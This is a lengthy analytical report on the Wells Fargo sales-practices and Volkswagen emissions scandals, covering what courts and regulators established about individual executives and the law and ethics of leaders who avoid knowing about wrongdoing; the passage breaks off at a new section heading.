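The 2020 agreement is the best check on the directors' report, because the bank promised not to contradict the agreement's facts in public. The directors wrote that the division's leaders failed to recognise the sales model as the root cause, but the bank later admitted in the agreement that they knew. The agreement also gives a better idea of scale, as it records that the bank referred more than 23,000 employees for investigation between 2011 and 2016.

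The agreement, however, offers little independent confirmation of the board's account of its own role. It says the Community Bank misled the directors, and prosecutors credited the board's investigation as part of the bank's cooperation. The statement of facts mentions the chief executive only as the person Tolstedt reported to, so it neither supports nor contradicts the directors' findings about Stumpf.

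Both parties' staff on the House Financial Services Committee published reports in March 2020, mainly about the bank's failure to reform after 2016. The Democrats' report, *The Real Wells Fargo* (2020), accused the board of letting managers submit inadequate plans to regulators and failing to hold those managers to account. It also found that until 2017 a bank policy had allowed misuse of legal privilege to hide documents from regulators and the board. That finding partly supports the directors' complaint that others withheld information from them. Elizabeth Duke, one of the four directors who had overseen the 2017 inquiry, resigned after the Democrats' report came out, saying she wanted to avoid distraction, according to the record of a House hearing.

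*Uniquely Flawed* (2020), by the Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee, put more weight on structure. It argued that after the financial crisis, other large banks gave central managers a view of the whole firm, while Wells Fargo kept its separate divisions. The two parties disagreed about which administration's regulators deserved more blame, but both criticised the board. Their agreement is useful evidence about the years after 2016, but it adds less on the earlier warnings because the Republicans cited the directors' own report for much of that history.

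The directors were most lenient about their own conduct before 2014. They admitted that the board should have centralised risk management sooner, demanded more detailed plans from 2014, and pressed Stumpf harder to replace Tolstedt. They maintained that before 2014 nobody had identified sales practices to them as a significant risk. The OCC found that since 2005 the board had regularly received reports showing sales misconduct as the largest category of ethics-line cases. Both statements can be true, because the information was in quarterly packs of 50 to 150 pages, alongside embezzlement and expense fraud, and rarely appeared in the summary. A director who read the packs closely could still have asked why sales misconduct was repeatedly the largest category, and none of the board's three admissions covers the failure to ask.

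Three important witnesses also declined to be interviewed: Tolstedt, Bacon and the division's former head of personnel, Debra Paterson. The investigators therefore could not confirm what Bacon had told executives in person or whether Paterson had ever challenged Tolstedt. A lawyer for Tolstedt said the bank was making her a scapegoat for broader problems, according to Fortune (2017). Even without her interview, the emails and the deleted figure show that she restricted information, but her reasons are harder to establish.

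The directors thought Tolstedt and Russ Anderson had probably wanted to handle the problem their own way, not to encourage wrongdoing. Tolstedt accepted better monitoring, lowered the goals a little, and visited European banks in 2013 to learn how they handled similar risks, all of which fit this view. But the bank's later admissions suggest that she was also protecting the cross-selling figure. Her division developed a version of the figure that counted only products customers had used, then decided not to publish it, partly because she and others feared investors would ask about past sales practices.

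## What courts and regulators have established about individual leaders

A Munich court convicted Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi subsidiary, over cars that Audi kept selling after the emissions scandal broke. Carrie Tolstedt, the former head of Wells Fargo's Community Bank, was convicted after admitting that she kept figures from bank examiners. Neither was convicted of starting the misconduct. No criminal court has decided what Martin Winterkorn knew about Volkswagen's software, and prosecutors never charged John Stumpf.

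The outcomes of these cases carry different weight as evidence. A guilty plea or final conviction is good proof, but usually only of the facts it covers. A German verdict under appeal is weaker, and the defendants are still presumed innocent. American regulators often close a case with a consent order, in which an executive accepts a penalty without admitting the regulator's allegations. An indictment gives only the prosecutors' version of events.

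### Engineers and managers at Volkswagen

Two Volkswagen managers pleaded guilty and received prison sentences in the United States, according to Newsday. In August 2017 a federal judge in Detroit sentenced James Liang, whose plea describes how the engineers came to choose the software, to 40 months in prison and a $200,000 fine. That was more than prosecutors had requested, although Liang had cooperated with them. In December the same judge gave seven years and a $400,000 fine to Oliver Schmidt, who had run Volkswagen's environmental office in Michigan until early 2015.

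Schmidt wrote to the judge that he felt misused by his company. He said that when he met a Californian official in August 2015, he followed a script approved by managers, including a senior in-house lawyer. His letter served his own interests, but Volkswagen had already admitted that supervisors approved a similar script for another meeting that month. The judge saw Schmidt as a key conspirator who had hoped to advance in the company. That supports the view that ambition drove some of the fraud, though a sentencing judge has no special insight into motive. Schmidt's case is poor evidence of implicit pressure because, by his own account, he was following instructions.

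In the main German verdict, on 26 May 2025, a court in Braunschweig convicted four former Volkswagen managers of fraud. The trial lasted nearly four years and included 175 days of hearings. Braunschweig's court district includes Volkswagen's headquarters. Fortune's *4 former Volkswagen managers convicted in ‘dieselgate’ emissions-cheating scandal* (2025) identifies three of the four, two of them only by first name and initial.

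| Former position | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Head of diesel engine development (Jens H.) | 4 years 6 months |
| Head of drive electronics (Hanno J.) | 2 years 7 months |
| Head of a department | 1 year 10 months, suspended |
| Board member for development, Volkswagen brand (Heinz-Jakob Neusser) | 1 year 3 months, suspended |

Neusser, the most senior of the four, received the shortest sentence. He sat on the board of the Volkswagen brand, not on the Management Board of the whole company. The judges' reasoning helps to explain his sentence. According to dpa-AFX's *Urteil zur Dieselaffäre* (2025), they found that each man had taken part in an organised fraud from the time he learned of the software. They put the damage at about €2.1 billion but did not hold the four equally responsible. They placed the former head of diesel development "at the centre of events" and gave him a longer sentence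 than the prosecution had asked for. Under this reasoning, an executive is liable for less of the fraud if prosecutors can prove his knowledge only for its later stages.

The former department head was also the first Volkswagen employee to admit the fraud to American authorities. His prison term was suspended, but he still has a conviction, which may not encourage other employees to come forward.

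All four defendants had presented themselves as scapegoats. The presiding judge, Christian Schütz, partly agreed that others shared the blame. He said that many people had developed the engines within a division of labour and a very hierarchical system, and that some with key roles never faced charges. This supports the view that the organisation was responsible for the fraud, rather than a few rogue individuals. But leaders in a hierarchy can pass down both explicit orders and unspoken expectations, and the judge's remark doesn't show which mattered more.

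Schütz also complained that witnesses had deliberately given false or vague evidence, in some cases because they had been involved themselves. He said one had lied shamelessly to the court. Prosecutors had dropped cases against some suspects in return for payments, which raised suspicion that witnesses had tailored their evidence to protect themselves. Schütz said his court would probably not have dropped some of those cases. By November 2026 there were 34 proceedings over alleged false testimony, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *VW-Dieselskandal - Neuer Anlauf für Betrugsprozess* (2026).

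The verdict was still under appeal in late November 2026. In this kind of appeal, called a *Revision*, the higher court reviews whether the trial court applied the law correctly, without rehearing witnesses. The appeal could overturn the convictions but will not produce a better account of what happened in the engine department.

### The trials still under way

Two more Braunschweig trials began in November 2025 and April 2026. The fourth was due to open on Monday 2 November 2026. Its defendants are three former managers accused of helping to develop the defeat device or failing to stop its development. One stayed away, citing his health, so prosecutors could not read out the charges. The presiding judge did not consider his absence properly excused, and the court had to begin again that Thursday.

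The defendant attended this time and paced the courtroom while the charges were read, saying that sitting or lying down hurt too much. He also complained about the burden of about 150 hearing days. After the session, the court had the 66-year-old arrested to ensure the trial could go ahead, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Haftbefehl gegen Angeklagten im VW-Dieselprozess erlassen*. A higher court later ruled the arrest unjustified and lifted the warrant, Autohaus' *VW-Dieselprozess* reported.

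The fifth and last large trial opened on 24 November 2026 against six former managers and employees, with more than 150 court dates set until December 2028. Prosecutors say the defendants knew about the illegal software and failed in their duty to stop the production and sale of the cars, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Abschließender VW-Dieselprozess in Braunschweig begonnen*. The charges cover more than nine million vehicles. If the court reaches a verdict, the ruling may reveal more than the first trial did about who could have stopped the fraud.

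Many suspects will never have a public trial. The fourth case involved 11 people, and prosecutors dropped the cases against eight of them in return for payments. A former head of Volkswagen Group of America was among the eight and paid €48,500, according to a newspaper report cited by the Ostfriesen-Zeitung. The fifth case was to have seven defendants, but the case against one of them ended on conditions before the trial opened. Such payments are not convictions and leave the allegations unproved.

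### Stadler's admission

Stadler ran Audi from 2007 to 2018 and is the highest-ranking former executive convicted in the scandal. He denied the charges for more than two years of his trial in Munich, then confessed in May 2023 after the judges indicated that a confession would keep him out of prison. In June they gave him a 21-month suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. The judgment was still subject to appeal in July 2025, according to Newsday.

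The German charge against Stadler was fraud by omission, which is more serious than carelessness, although English-language reports, including Fortune's, often call it fraud by negligence. Stadler said through his lawyer that he had not known the cars were rigged, but had recognised and accepted the possibility. He had failed to make sure that dealers and customers learned of it.

In his confession, the chief executive admitted that he suspected a problem and let sales continue, which is close to what critics of tone at the top have in mind. However, the confession concerns the period after September 2015, when the whole industry knew about Volkswagen's defeat devices. It does not show that he ignored warnings while the fraud was secret, and a defendant who confesses to avoid prison has reason to accept the court's description of his state of mind.

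### What Winterkorn knew, and when

The most important document in the case against Winterkorn is a memo dated 23 May 2014, shortly after the American road tests. Bernd Gottweis, a product-safety manager known inside Volkswagen as a firefighter, wrote it. *VW’s ex-CEO Winterkorn ‘Knew About Defeat Device in Early 2014’* (Smith, 2016) quotes extracts published by the newspaper *Bild*. Gottweis wrote that Volkswagen could give the authorities "no well-founded explanation for the dramatically higher NOx emissions". He expected them to examine whether the company had installed a defeat device.

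Volkswagen acknowledged the memo in March 2016, about two weeks after *Bild*'s then-unconfirmed report. The company said that staff had included it in Winterkorn's weekend reading, but that it had no record of whether he had taken notice of it. According to German media reports cited by Smith, Winterkorn told Jones Day, the law firm that investigated the scandal for Volkswagen, that he had known in May 2014 about excess emissions in America but not about a defeat device. If those reports are right, the remaining dispute is about how much he understood and why he did not find out more.

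In the memo, Gottweis warned only that the authorities would suspect a defeat device, not that the cars had one. American prosecutors charged him in January 2017, alleging that engineers had explained the software to him in July 2012 and that he had told them to destroy the document they used. The allegation matches what Volkswagen admitted about the manager it called Supervisor E, but no American court has tried Gottweis. If the prosecutors are right, he knew about the device when he warned Winterkorn, the chief executive, but mentioned it only as something the authorities would suspect. This would have helped to protect Gottweis, and it also left Winterkorn able to say that nobody had told him about the device.

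According to Willems's *Pich V. Winterkorn Row Triggered By VW Dieselgate Scandal*, which relays a *Bild am Sonntag* report by way of Bloomberg, Jones Day found that Ferdinand Piëch had questioned Winterkorn about the American investigation in March 2015, after the Geneva motor show. Winterkorn reportedly replied that he had everything under control. In 2017 German media reported that Piëch had also told investigators that he informed senior members of the Supervisory Board about the problem in spring 2015. They denied it, and Volkswagen rejected his claims.

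Piëch had a motive to blame the people he accused, because he had lost a power struggle to them. His story also raises a question about his own conduct, since as chairman he could have ordered an inquiry. He died in 2019 without repeating the allegation in a public trial, where lawyers could have questioned him.

The next disputed event is a meeting in Wolfsburg on 27 July 2015, less than eight weeks before the scandal became public. In its March 2016 statement, Volkswagen said that employees had discussed the diesel problem alongside a regular meeting about product defects, with Winterkorn and Herbert Diess, the new head of the Volkswagen brand, present. The company could not reconstruct the details and said it was unclear whether those present understood that the software broke American law. It also said that Winterkorn had asked for further clarification.

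American prosecutors gave a much more damaging account when they unsealed an indictment of Winterkorn in May 2018. They alleged that staff had clearly explained to him how Volkswagen was deceiving regulators, and that he had approved a plan to continue. Germany does not extradite its citizens to the United States, so no American jury has heard the evidence. In both accounts the subject came up in front of him in July, but they differ on whether he was told enough to know that it was a crime.

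Prosecutors in Braunschweig charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, with fraud, with misleading investors in September 2015 about the likely penalties, and with giving false evidence to a parliamentary committee in 2017. His trial began in September 2024. Winterkorn told the court that he had not demanded, promoted or tolerated the use of the emissions-cheating software, according to dpa-AFX's *Dieselprozess gegen Winterkorn vorerst gestoppt* (2025). He has said that he accepted political responsibility by resigning but did nothing criminal, and that he learned of the practice only shortly before it became public. An accident at home interrupted the trial after a few days. On 1 July 2025 the court provisionally halted the case because Winterkorn, then 78, was too ill to be tried. It can resume if he recovers.

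Even a conviction of Winterkorn would leave much of the tone-at-the-top question open. German prosecutors dated his knowledge of the software to May 2014, more than seven years after Supervisor B approved it. Proof of that would show how he reacted to bad news once it reached him, but not whether his temper or his targets had kept it from reaching him earlier. Only the SEC's allegation about a November 2007 meeting would put his knowledge near the start of the fraud, and no court has found that allegation true.

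In March 2021 Volkswagen's Supervisory Board announced the company's own claim against Winterkorn, saying he had breached his duty of care from 27 July 2015 onwards. It said he had failed to have the software in the American cars investigated fully and promptly, and had not made sure that regulators received truthful answers. His lawyers rejected this. The board blamed him only for the last weeks of a nine-year fraud, and was itself under criticism for weak oversight.

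Three months later Winterkorn agreed to pay €11.2 million and Stadler €4.1 million, while insurers agreed to contribute about €270 million. Volkswagen puts the total cost of the scandal at about €33 billion, so Winterkorn's payment would cover roughly one euro in every 3,000. Shareholders approved the deals in July 2021, but some went to court. In September 2025 Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent the dispute over the two men's settlements back to the appeal court in Celle. In October 2026 the Celle court declared the shareholders' approval of Stadler's settlement ineffective, according to ntv's *Gericht kippt VW-Vergleich mit Ex-Audi-Chef Stadler* (2026). Tageblatt's *Gericht kippt Volkswagens Deal mit früherem Audi-Chef* (2026) put the damage attributed to him at about €300 million, more than 70 times what he was to pay. In the dispute over the vote, the courts have not decided whether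 either man breached his duties.

### Pay, bans and fines at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo's board punished its leaders by taking back pay, which is called a clawback when the executive has already received the money. Stumpf lost about $69 million in shares and pay, and Tolstedt lost more than $65 million in shares and options, mostly through decisions the directors announced in September 2016 and April 2017. Each lost much more this way than they later paid to regulators. But no court tested the board's reasons, and the directors were under pressure to show that they had acted when they set the amounts.

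Stumpf's case never reached a hearing. In January 2020 he accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million fine in a consent order with the OCC, without admitting or denying its findings. That November he paid $2.5 million to settle with the SEC. The SEC said he had certified statements to investors that his subordinates had prepared, without making sure they were accurate, after warnings that the cross-selling figure was misleading. Neither regulator accused him of ordering anyone to open a fake account.

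Tolstedt is the only former Wells Fargo executive to face criminal charges over the scandal. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to one count of obstructing a bank examination. The charge concerned the memo prepared for the board's risk committee in May 2015, which she knew would also go to the OCC. The memo left out how many employees had been dismissed or had resigned over sales-practice misconduct, and that the Community Bank investigated only a very small share of the employees its monitoring had flagged.

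In her guilty plea, Tolstedt admitted that her omissions when reporting upwards were an attempt to obstruct, which the directors could not establish in 2017. She did not admit wanting staff to cheat or knowing that her goals made them do it, and her crime did not cover the pressure she put on them. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation, including six months of home confinement, and fined her $100,000. In a separate settlement with the OCC, she accepted a ban from banking and a $17 million penalty.

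The OCC brought cases against 11 former executives. Eight settled before a final decision, for a total of $43.175 million (OCC, 2025). Two managers who are not in the table paid a combined $750,000 of that.

| Executive | Position | End of the case | Penalty paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | Settled January 2020 | $17.5 million |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the Community Bank | Settled March 2023 | $17 million |
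| James Strother | General counsel | Settled January 2021 | $3.5 million |
| Hope Hardison | Director of human resources | Settled January 2020 | $2.25 million |
| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | Settled January 2020 | $1.25 million |
| Matthew Raphaelson | Head of strategic planning and finance, Community Bank | Settled September 2020 | $925,000 |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | Ordered to pay $7 million; settled April 2025 | $100,000 |
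| Paul McLinko | Executive audit director | Ordered to pay $1.5 million; settled April 2025 | $50,000 |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Risk officer, Community Bank | Ordered to pay $10 million; settled October 2025 | Nothing |

The last three, Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko, contested their cases. Christopher McNeil, an administrative law judge, heard them over 38 days. He found that Russ Anderson had repeatedly played down the misconduct, had failed to credibly challenge the bonus scheme, and had given examiners false or incomplete information. He also found that Julian and McLinko had failed to plan audits that would detect the cheating, and that McLinko had not stayed independent of the Community Bank. McNeil recommended penalties for all three, and the acting head of the OCC confirmed them in January 2025.

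Russ Anderson and the two auditors all appealed to federal courts. The auditors settled in April, and the OCC (2025) announced that their combined penalties would be $150,000 instead of $8.5 million. In October, with oral argument approaching, the agency settled with Russ Anderson without a penalty and dropped its ban on her working in banking. She may work at a bank again if she shows its chief executive or president a copy of the order. The settlements reduced the combined penalties for all three from $18.5 million to $150,000, less than 1% of the original amount.

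The settlements do not show that the findings were wrong, because the OCC may have settled for reasons unrelated to what Russ Anderson did. American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports an OCC spokesperson's statement that every action had been warranted and that the bank had clawed back millions of dollars from Russ Anderson. Her lawyers said that the agency had finally understood that its case never had merit. McNeil, by then retired, guessed that the OCC did not expect federal appeals courts to support it. His guess is plausible because the Supreme Court had restricted another agency's use of its own judges to impose fines for fraud in 2024, and the Trump administration was hostile to such tribunals. Another possible reason is that the OCC got a new head in July 2025.

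The amounts individuals paid do not measure their blame. Loughlin and Hardison, who had both pressed the Community Bank for answers, settled early and paid $3.5 million between them, while Russ Anderson contested the case for more than five years and paid nothing. The bank's corporate insurance covered the lawyers for the three who fought their cases, which American Banker estimated cost many tens of millions of dollars.

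### Why proof thins out higher up

The engineers' work left evidence in Volkswagen's engine software, where specialists could read the test profiles, and in emails that showed who had objected. A chief executive's contribution, if there was one, would consist mostly of targets, questions and reactions in meetings. Unless somebody took good notes, prosecutors must reconstruct these from the memories of people who may be suspects themselves. The dispute over the July 2015 meeting, for example, is about what staff said aloud and how much the chief executive understood.

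Missing files make it harder to establish what individual leaders knew. Volkswagen recovered many of the documents that employees deleted in August 2015, but the rest might have incriminated senior executives or shown that subordinates had deceived them. At Wells Fargo, more of the records survived, but nobody the directors interviewed could recall why the 1% figure was removed.

Bargaining also keeps evidence from being tested. Settling spares defendants the risk of a worse result and authorities the risk of losing. Stadler's confession, Tolstedt's single count, Stumpf's consent order and the payments in Braunschweig were reasonable choices for the people who made them, but each ended or avoided questioning that might have shown how pressure travelled through the company. A penalty from a regulator may well make prosecutors less eager to bring a case. McNeil went further and suggested that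 an agency rules out criminal charges when it uses its own tribunal, but Tolstedt faced both.

An executive who had arranged not to know and one deceived by subordinates would leave much the same record: few written orders, ambiguous memos and sincere-sounding denials. The lack of proof therefore does not show that leaders carefully covered their tracks. Telling the two kinds of executive apart requires witnesses who were in the room, and they become less useful as time passes. The last hearing dates in Braunschweig are in December 2028, more than 22 years after the engineer's emailed warning of May 2006.

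## The law and ethics of leaders who never give an illegal order

Suppose Ruth Adler runs a company that makes gas boilers. She tells her chief engineer that a new model must pass the official safety test by October and sell at the price already advertised. He says this will be hard. She tells him to find a way and asks nothing more. In October he reports that the boiler has passed. His team has programmed it to burn more cleanly whenever it detects the test.

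Adler gave no illegal order, and nobody told her about the cheating. She may still have broken the law, depending on the country, the product and what she suspected when the engineer brought her the good news.

### Intent and conspiracy

To convict Adler of conspiracy in an American federal court, prosecutors would have to prove that she agreed with someone to commit a crime and intended that the crime be committed. For most federal conspiracies, they would also have to prove that one of the conspirators took a step towards committing it.

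The agreement in a conspiracy can be unspoken. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler that had sold a small-town doctor far more morphine than a lawful practice could use. Prosecutors had no evidence of a spoken deal, but the wholesaler had encouraged bulk orders for several years, and the Court inferred that it meant to help the doctor break the law.

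Adler's "Find a way" could also confirm an unspoken agreement to cheat, if she and the engineer both understood that cheating was the only way. But he told her only that the job would be hard, and engineers often say that about work they go on to do honestly. If he had told her that the boiler could pass only with rigged software, her reply would have been an instruction to rig it.

German courts take a broader view of intent, which includes recognising that a crime may be happening and accepting that possibility. Rupert Stadler of Audi was convicted of fraud on this basis. If Adler thought in October that the engineers might have rigged the test and let sales begin anyway, a German court could convict her too. If she seriously trusted that the result was genuine, she was at most careless, which is not enough for fraud in Germany.

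### Willful blindness

American courts can treat a person who deliberately avoided learning a fact as if they had known it, a doctrine called willful blindness. In the leading case, *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer named Pentalpha copied a French company's deep fryer for sale in America. Pentalpha had bought the original in Hong Kong, where products usually carry no American patent markings. It then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him that the design was a copy. The Supreme Court could see no reason for this silence except to manufacture "a claim of plausible deniability".

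In *Global-Tech*, the Supreme Court held that willful blindness requires a defendant to believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and to take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. This excludes reckless defendants, who merely know of a substantial and unjustified risk, and negligent ones, who should have known of the risk but did not. *Global-Tech* was a civil case, but the justices took the doctrine from criminal law, where nearly every federal appeals court had already adopted it.

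Adler probably meets neither requirement. A warning that something is hard doesn't make fraud highly probable, and she took no steps to avoid learning the truth. The legal philosopher Alex Sarch (2019) gives a clearer, hypothetical case in an excerpt from *Criminally Ignorant*. The chief executive of a car company suspects that middle managers are doctoring emissions tests. When his advisers offer to investigate, he tells them to spend the money on the new headquarters, never to raise the subject again and to keep away from engineers who might know. Adler would have come close to this if the engineer had offered to show her how the boiler passed and she had told him to keep it to himself.

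Sarch thinks a person's suspicion can be serious enough even if they don't believe the fact is probable. His example is a courier who sees a 30% to 40% chance that a suitcase contains drugs and deliberately doesn't look. He also counts a deliberate failure to take reasonably available steps to learn the fact, whereas the Supreme Court wrote of deliberate "actions". This difference matters for Adler because, after "find a way", she did nothing more and asked no questions. Under Sarch's definition, prosecutors could argue that she had serious suspicions and chose not to ask, but under a strict reading of the Court's words, they would need to find a deliberate action she took.

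Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in his dissent that "willful blindness is not knowledge", and that judges should not widen a statute by analogy. Husak and Callender, in *Wilful Ignorance, Knowledge, and the "Equal Culpability" Thesis*, had earlier examined how the willful blindness doctrine conflicts with the principle of legality, which lets courts punish people only for what the law defines as a crime. Kennedy thought juries could manage without the doctrine, because an effort to avoid proof is often good evidence that the person already knew. If he was right, a jury may still convict a leader who refuses to look, by finding that the leader already knew.

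### Duties to prevent and to supervise

For some offences, prosecutors don't need to prove that a leader knew or suspected anything. Under the responsible corporate officer rule, an executive can be guilty for failing to prevent or promptly correct a violation when they had the authority to do so. The leading case is the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Park* (1975).

John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in a Philadelphia warehouse. Late in 1971 its inspectors found similar conditions in Baltimore, and some food there was still contaminated when they returned the following March. Park testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive than what they were already doing. A jury convicted him on five counts,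 and the court fined him $50 for each.

The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. It accepted that a defendant who was powerless to prevent a violation has a defence. But even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, the majority thought Park could ensure basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. The Philadelphia letter also counted against him, because it had given him notice that his system of delegation was not working. Justice Potter Stewart, dissenting, agreed that negligence could justify a conviction. But he objected that the trial judge had never explained this to the jurors, and had given them what was in effect a circular instruction to convict Park if they found him guilty.

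If Adler's company made baby food and her staff had faked a hygiene test, she could be convicted on this basis even if she had suspected nothing. Different rules apply to boilers and to Volkswagen's cars. The criminal provisions of the American Clean Air Act cover "any responsible corporate officer", but most of the offences still require proof that somebody acted knowingly.

Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has a civil version of the duty to prevent wrongdoing. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf for failing to oversee it. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996) that directors must try in good faith to set up systems that bring them timely and accurate information, including about whether the company is obeying the law. According to the New York Law Journal (2020), shareholders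 can claim either that the directors set up no reporting system at all or that they had one and consciously failed to monitor it. Such claims are hard to prove because, as the Delaware Supreme Court noted, *Caremark* requires a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight.

The duty of oversight now covers executives too. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation* (2023), shareholders accused David Fairhurst, the company's global head of personnel, of ignoring sexual harassment across the company and taking part in it. He argued that Delaware law recognised no oversight claims against officers, but the judge disagreed. The law firm Goodwin (2023) explains that most officers answer for warning signs in their own area, while a chief executive's duty covers the whole company. An officer with credible information that the company is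 breaking the law "cannot turn a blind eye". According to the law firm Morris James, an officer breaches the duty only by consciously failing to set up an information system or consciously ignoring warnings. Duane Morris (2023) reported that the claim against Fairhurst later failed on procedural grounds because the shareholders had not shown that they were entitled to sue on the company's behalf.

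Adler received no warning of lawbreaking, so shareholders would have to challenge the way information reached her. Their case would be stronger if she knew that only the chief engineer reported on his own team's safety tests and did nothing to change that. Wells Fargo's directors faced oversight claims of this kind, which a federal judge let proceed in 2017. Insurers later agreed to pay $240 million to settle the lawsuit.

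German law is harder on Adler because negligence is enough for liability. Section 130 of the Regulatory Offences Act applies to owners of businesses and, through another section, to the executives who run them. They commit an offence if they intentionally or negligently fail to supervise properly and someone in the business then breaks one of its legal duties. Prosecutors must also show that proper supervision would have prevented the breach or made it much more difficult. Supervision includes choosing supervisors carefully and checking on them. An individual can be fined up to €1 million if the underlying breach was a crime.

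Prosecutors in Braunschweig used this provision in June 2018 to fine Volkswagen itself €1 billion over lapses of supervision in engine development. Of this, €5 million, the maximum for negligence, was punishment, and the other €995 million took back the company's economic gain. Prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone on the Management Board knew about the software to impose the fine.

A German prosecutor would have a fair case against Adler. She had fixed both the price and the date, her own expert had told her that meeting both was difficult, and an independent repeat of the test under slightly different conditions might have exposed the software. She could reply that a careful manager would have trusted an official test result, which is reasonable unless the industry already had a history of rigged tests.

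Since 2016, Britain has required each senior manager of a bank to have a written statement of responsibilities, to try to settle in advance who must answer for what. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take. The regulators must prove this failure. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the requirement before the regime began.

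In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, a British bank regulator, fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620. He had not made sure the bank properly checked whether a supplier was ready to run its new computer system. The system failed when TSB switched to it in 2018, and many customers had trouble reaching their accounts. Nobody accused him of wanting the failure or knowing it would happen. If Adler ran a division of a British bank, accepting a surprising success without asking how her staff had achieved it would put her in a similar position.

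### Is arranging not to know as bad as knowing?

*Contrived Ignorance*, by the legal philosopher David Luban (1999), takes many of its examples from legal practice. Criminal defence lawyers rarely ask clients whether they committed the crime. They ask what evidence the police have and cut off clients who seem too eager to confess, so that the lawyers can later deny knowing the truth.

Luban judges people who avoid the truth by why they avoid it and what they would have done if they had learned it. He compares some to foxes, who want the wrong done and arrange their ignorance as protection, and others to ostriches, who don't want to face a hard choice. A fox can be worse than someone who knows about the wrong, because the fox's ignorance is part of the plan. An ostrich who would have gone ahead anyway is about as bad as someone who knew. One who would have stopped is less bad, but still to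 blame for avoiding the choice.

Adler could be any of these. She might have said "find a way" because she wanted the boiler rigged and wanted to be able to deny it. She might have sensed trouble and preferred not to deal with it. Or, had she learned the truth, she might have been horrified and recalled every boiler. Luban's test is hard to apply because she would have said the same things in the same meetings in all three cases. Adler herself may not know what she would have done, because by not asking she avoided having to choose.

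Hellman (2009), in *Willfully Blind for Good Reason*, argues that contrived ignorance is culpable when the decision to stay ignorant is unjustified. Lawyers and doctors, for example, can be justified in not probing whether a client or patient is truthful. This standard depends less on guessing at motives, and it suits business well. Adler has a good reason not to inspect every test, because a chief executive who did would have no time to run the company. That reason is much weaker for the one product that her chief engineer had told her would have difficulty passing its safety test.

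Sarch compares two people who are identical except that one knows a fact and the other is willfully ignorant of it. Courts assume the two are equally to blame, but he thinks this is true only in some cases and that the willful ignorance doctrine should be narrower. He also argues that no kind of ignorance can, by itself, substitute for purpose. A leader who avoids learning that staff are cheating may deserve the same punishment as one who knows, but that does not mean she set out to have them cheat.

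### When everyone has only part of the responsibility

Other people at Adler's company also contributed to the fraud. The sales director advertised the price before anyone had built the boiler. A programmer wrote the code that detected the test, perhaps believing that it was for calibration. A technician ran the test as instructed. In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

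Robert Jackall, a sociologist who interviewed managers at American companies for *Moral Mazes* (1988), found that corporate hierarchy encouraged bosses to stay ignorant of details. Bosses set general goals and left the details to subordinates, but received credit for their subordinates' successes. Not knowing the details spared the bosses guilty knowledge and let them blame somebody below when things went wrong. A manager could benefit from this arrangement without having designed it, which makes it hard to tell Luban's foxes, who deliberately avoid knowing, from people who work the way their own bosses did.

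One response is to hold the company responsible for what its employees knew. Sarch argues that courts can treat a company as knowing facts that some employees culpably kept from others. That would fit Wells Fargo, where someone removed the 1% dismissal figure before the board's risk committee could see it. But shareholders would pay most of any fine, and the employees who blocked the information might pay nothing.

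Responsibility also doesn't have to shrink as more people share it. The engineer is fully to blame for rigging the boiler, even if Adler is to blame for the conditions in which he did it. Under the British regime, a senior manager whose written duties include product testing can't easily use the common excuse that testing was somebody else's job.

### The case against wider liability

None of the rules described here makes it an offence to set a demanding goal. Such goals are normal in business and often good, since many useful products exist because somebody refused to accept that they were too difficult. If Adler risked prosecution whenever she told an engineer to find a way, she would set easier targets, and customers would get worse boilers. But she can keep her target and still ask how the team met it, which takes an hour of her time or means paying for a second test. It also seems unfair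 to punish her for a choice that the engineer, an adult professional, made freely, but the complaint against her is about her own supervision, and his guilt doesn't answer it.

Hindsight is a more serious problem. After the fraud comes out, "this will be hard" sounds like a warning, although Adler may have heard it about ten other projects that ended honestly. Judges and juries can easily make this mistake when they decide what a manager "should have known". They can limit it by relying on records of what the leader had received and by checking whether similar warnings came to nothing. The case against Park was stronger than the case against Adler on this point because Park had received a letter about one warehouse before inspectors found the same problem in another. Delaware's requirement of a conscious failure protects leaders from hindsight more firmly, but it also lets many careless ones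 go.

Critics also fear that liability would lead employees to hide even more bad news. If a written warning can convict the person who receives it, subordinates will phone instead of writing, and lawyers will edit what gets written down. The FDA's letter to Park became evidence against him, and Volkswagen and Wells Fargo employees hid information partly because they feared legal consequences. But this objection is strongest against rules that depend on knowledge, because those rules reward a leader for not knowing. *Mens Rea and the Cost of Ignorance*, an essay in the *Virginia Law Review*, predicts that liability without proof of knowledge is most useful where an offender loses almost nothing by staying ignorant. Adler was in that position as long as the boiler sold.

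A duty to take reasonable steps gives Adler a reason to ask whether anyone is cheating, because asking becomes her defence. It could also produce a lot of empty paperwork, with engineers signing forms to say that nobody had cheated. The question is useful only if it goes to someone who can answer honestly without losing their job. If Adler asks an independent tester and the engineers deceive the tester too, she has a good defence in Germany and under the British banking rules. She would also have faced a much lower risk of conviction by an American jury than Park did.

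## What comparison with other carmakers and banks shows

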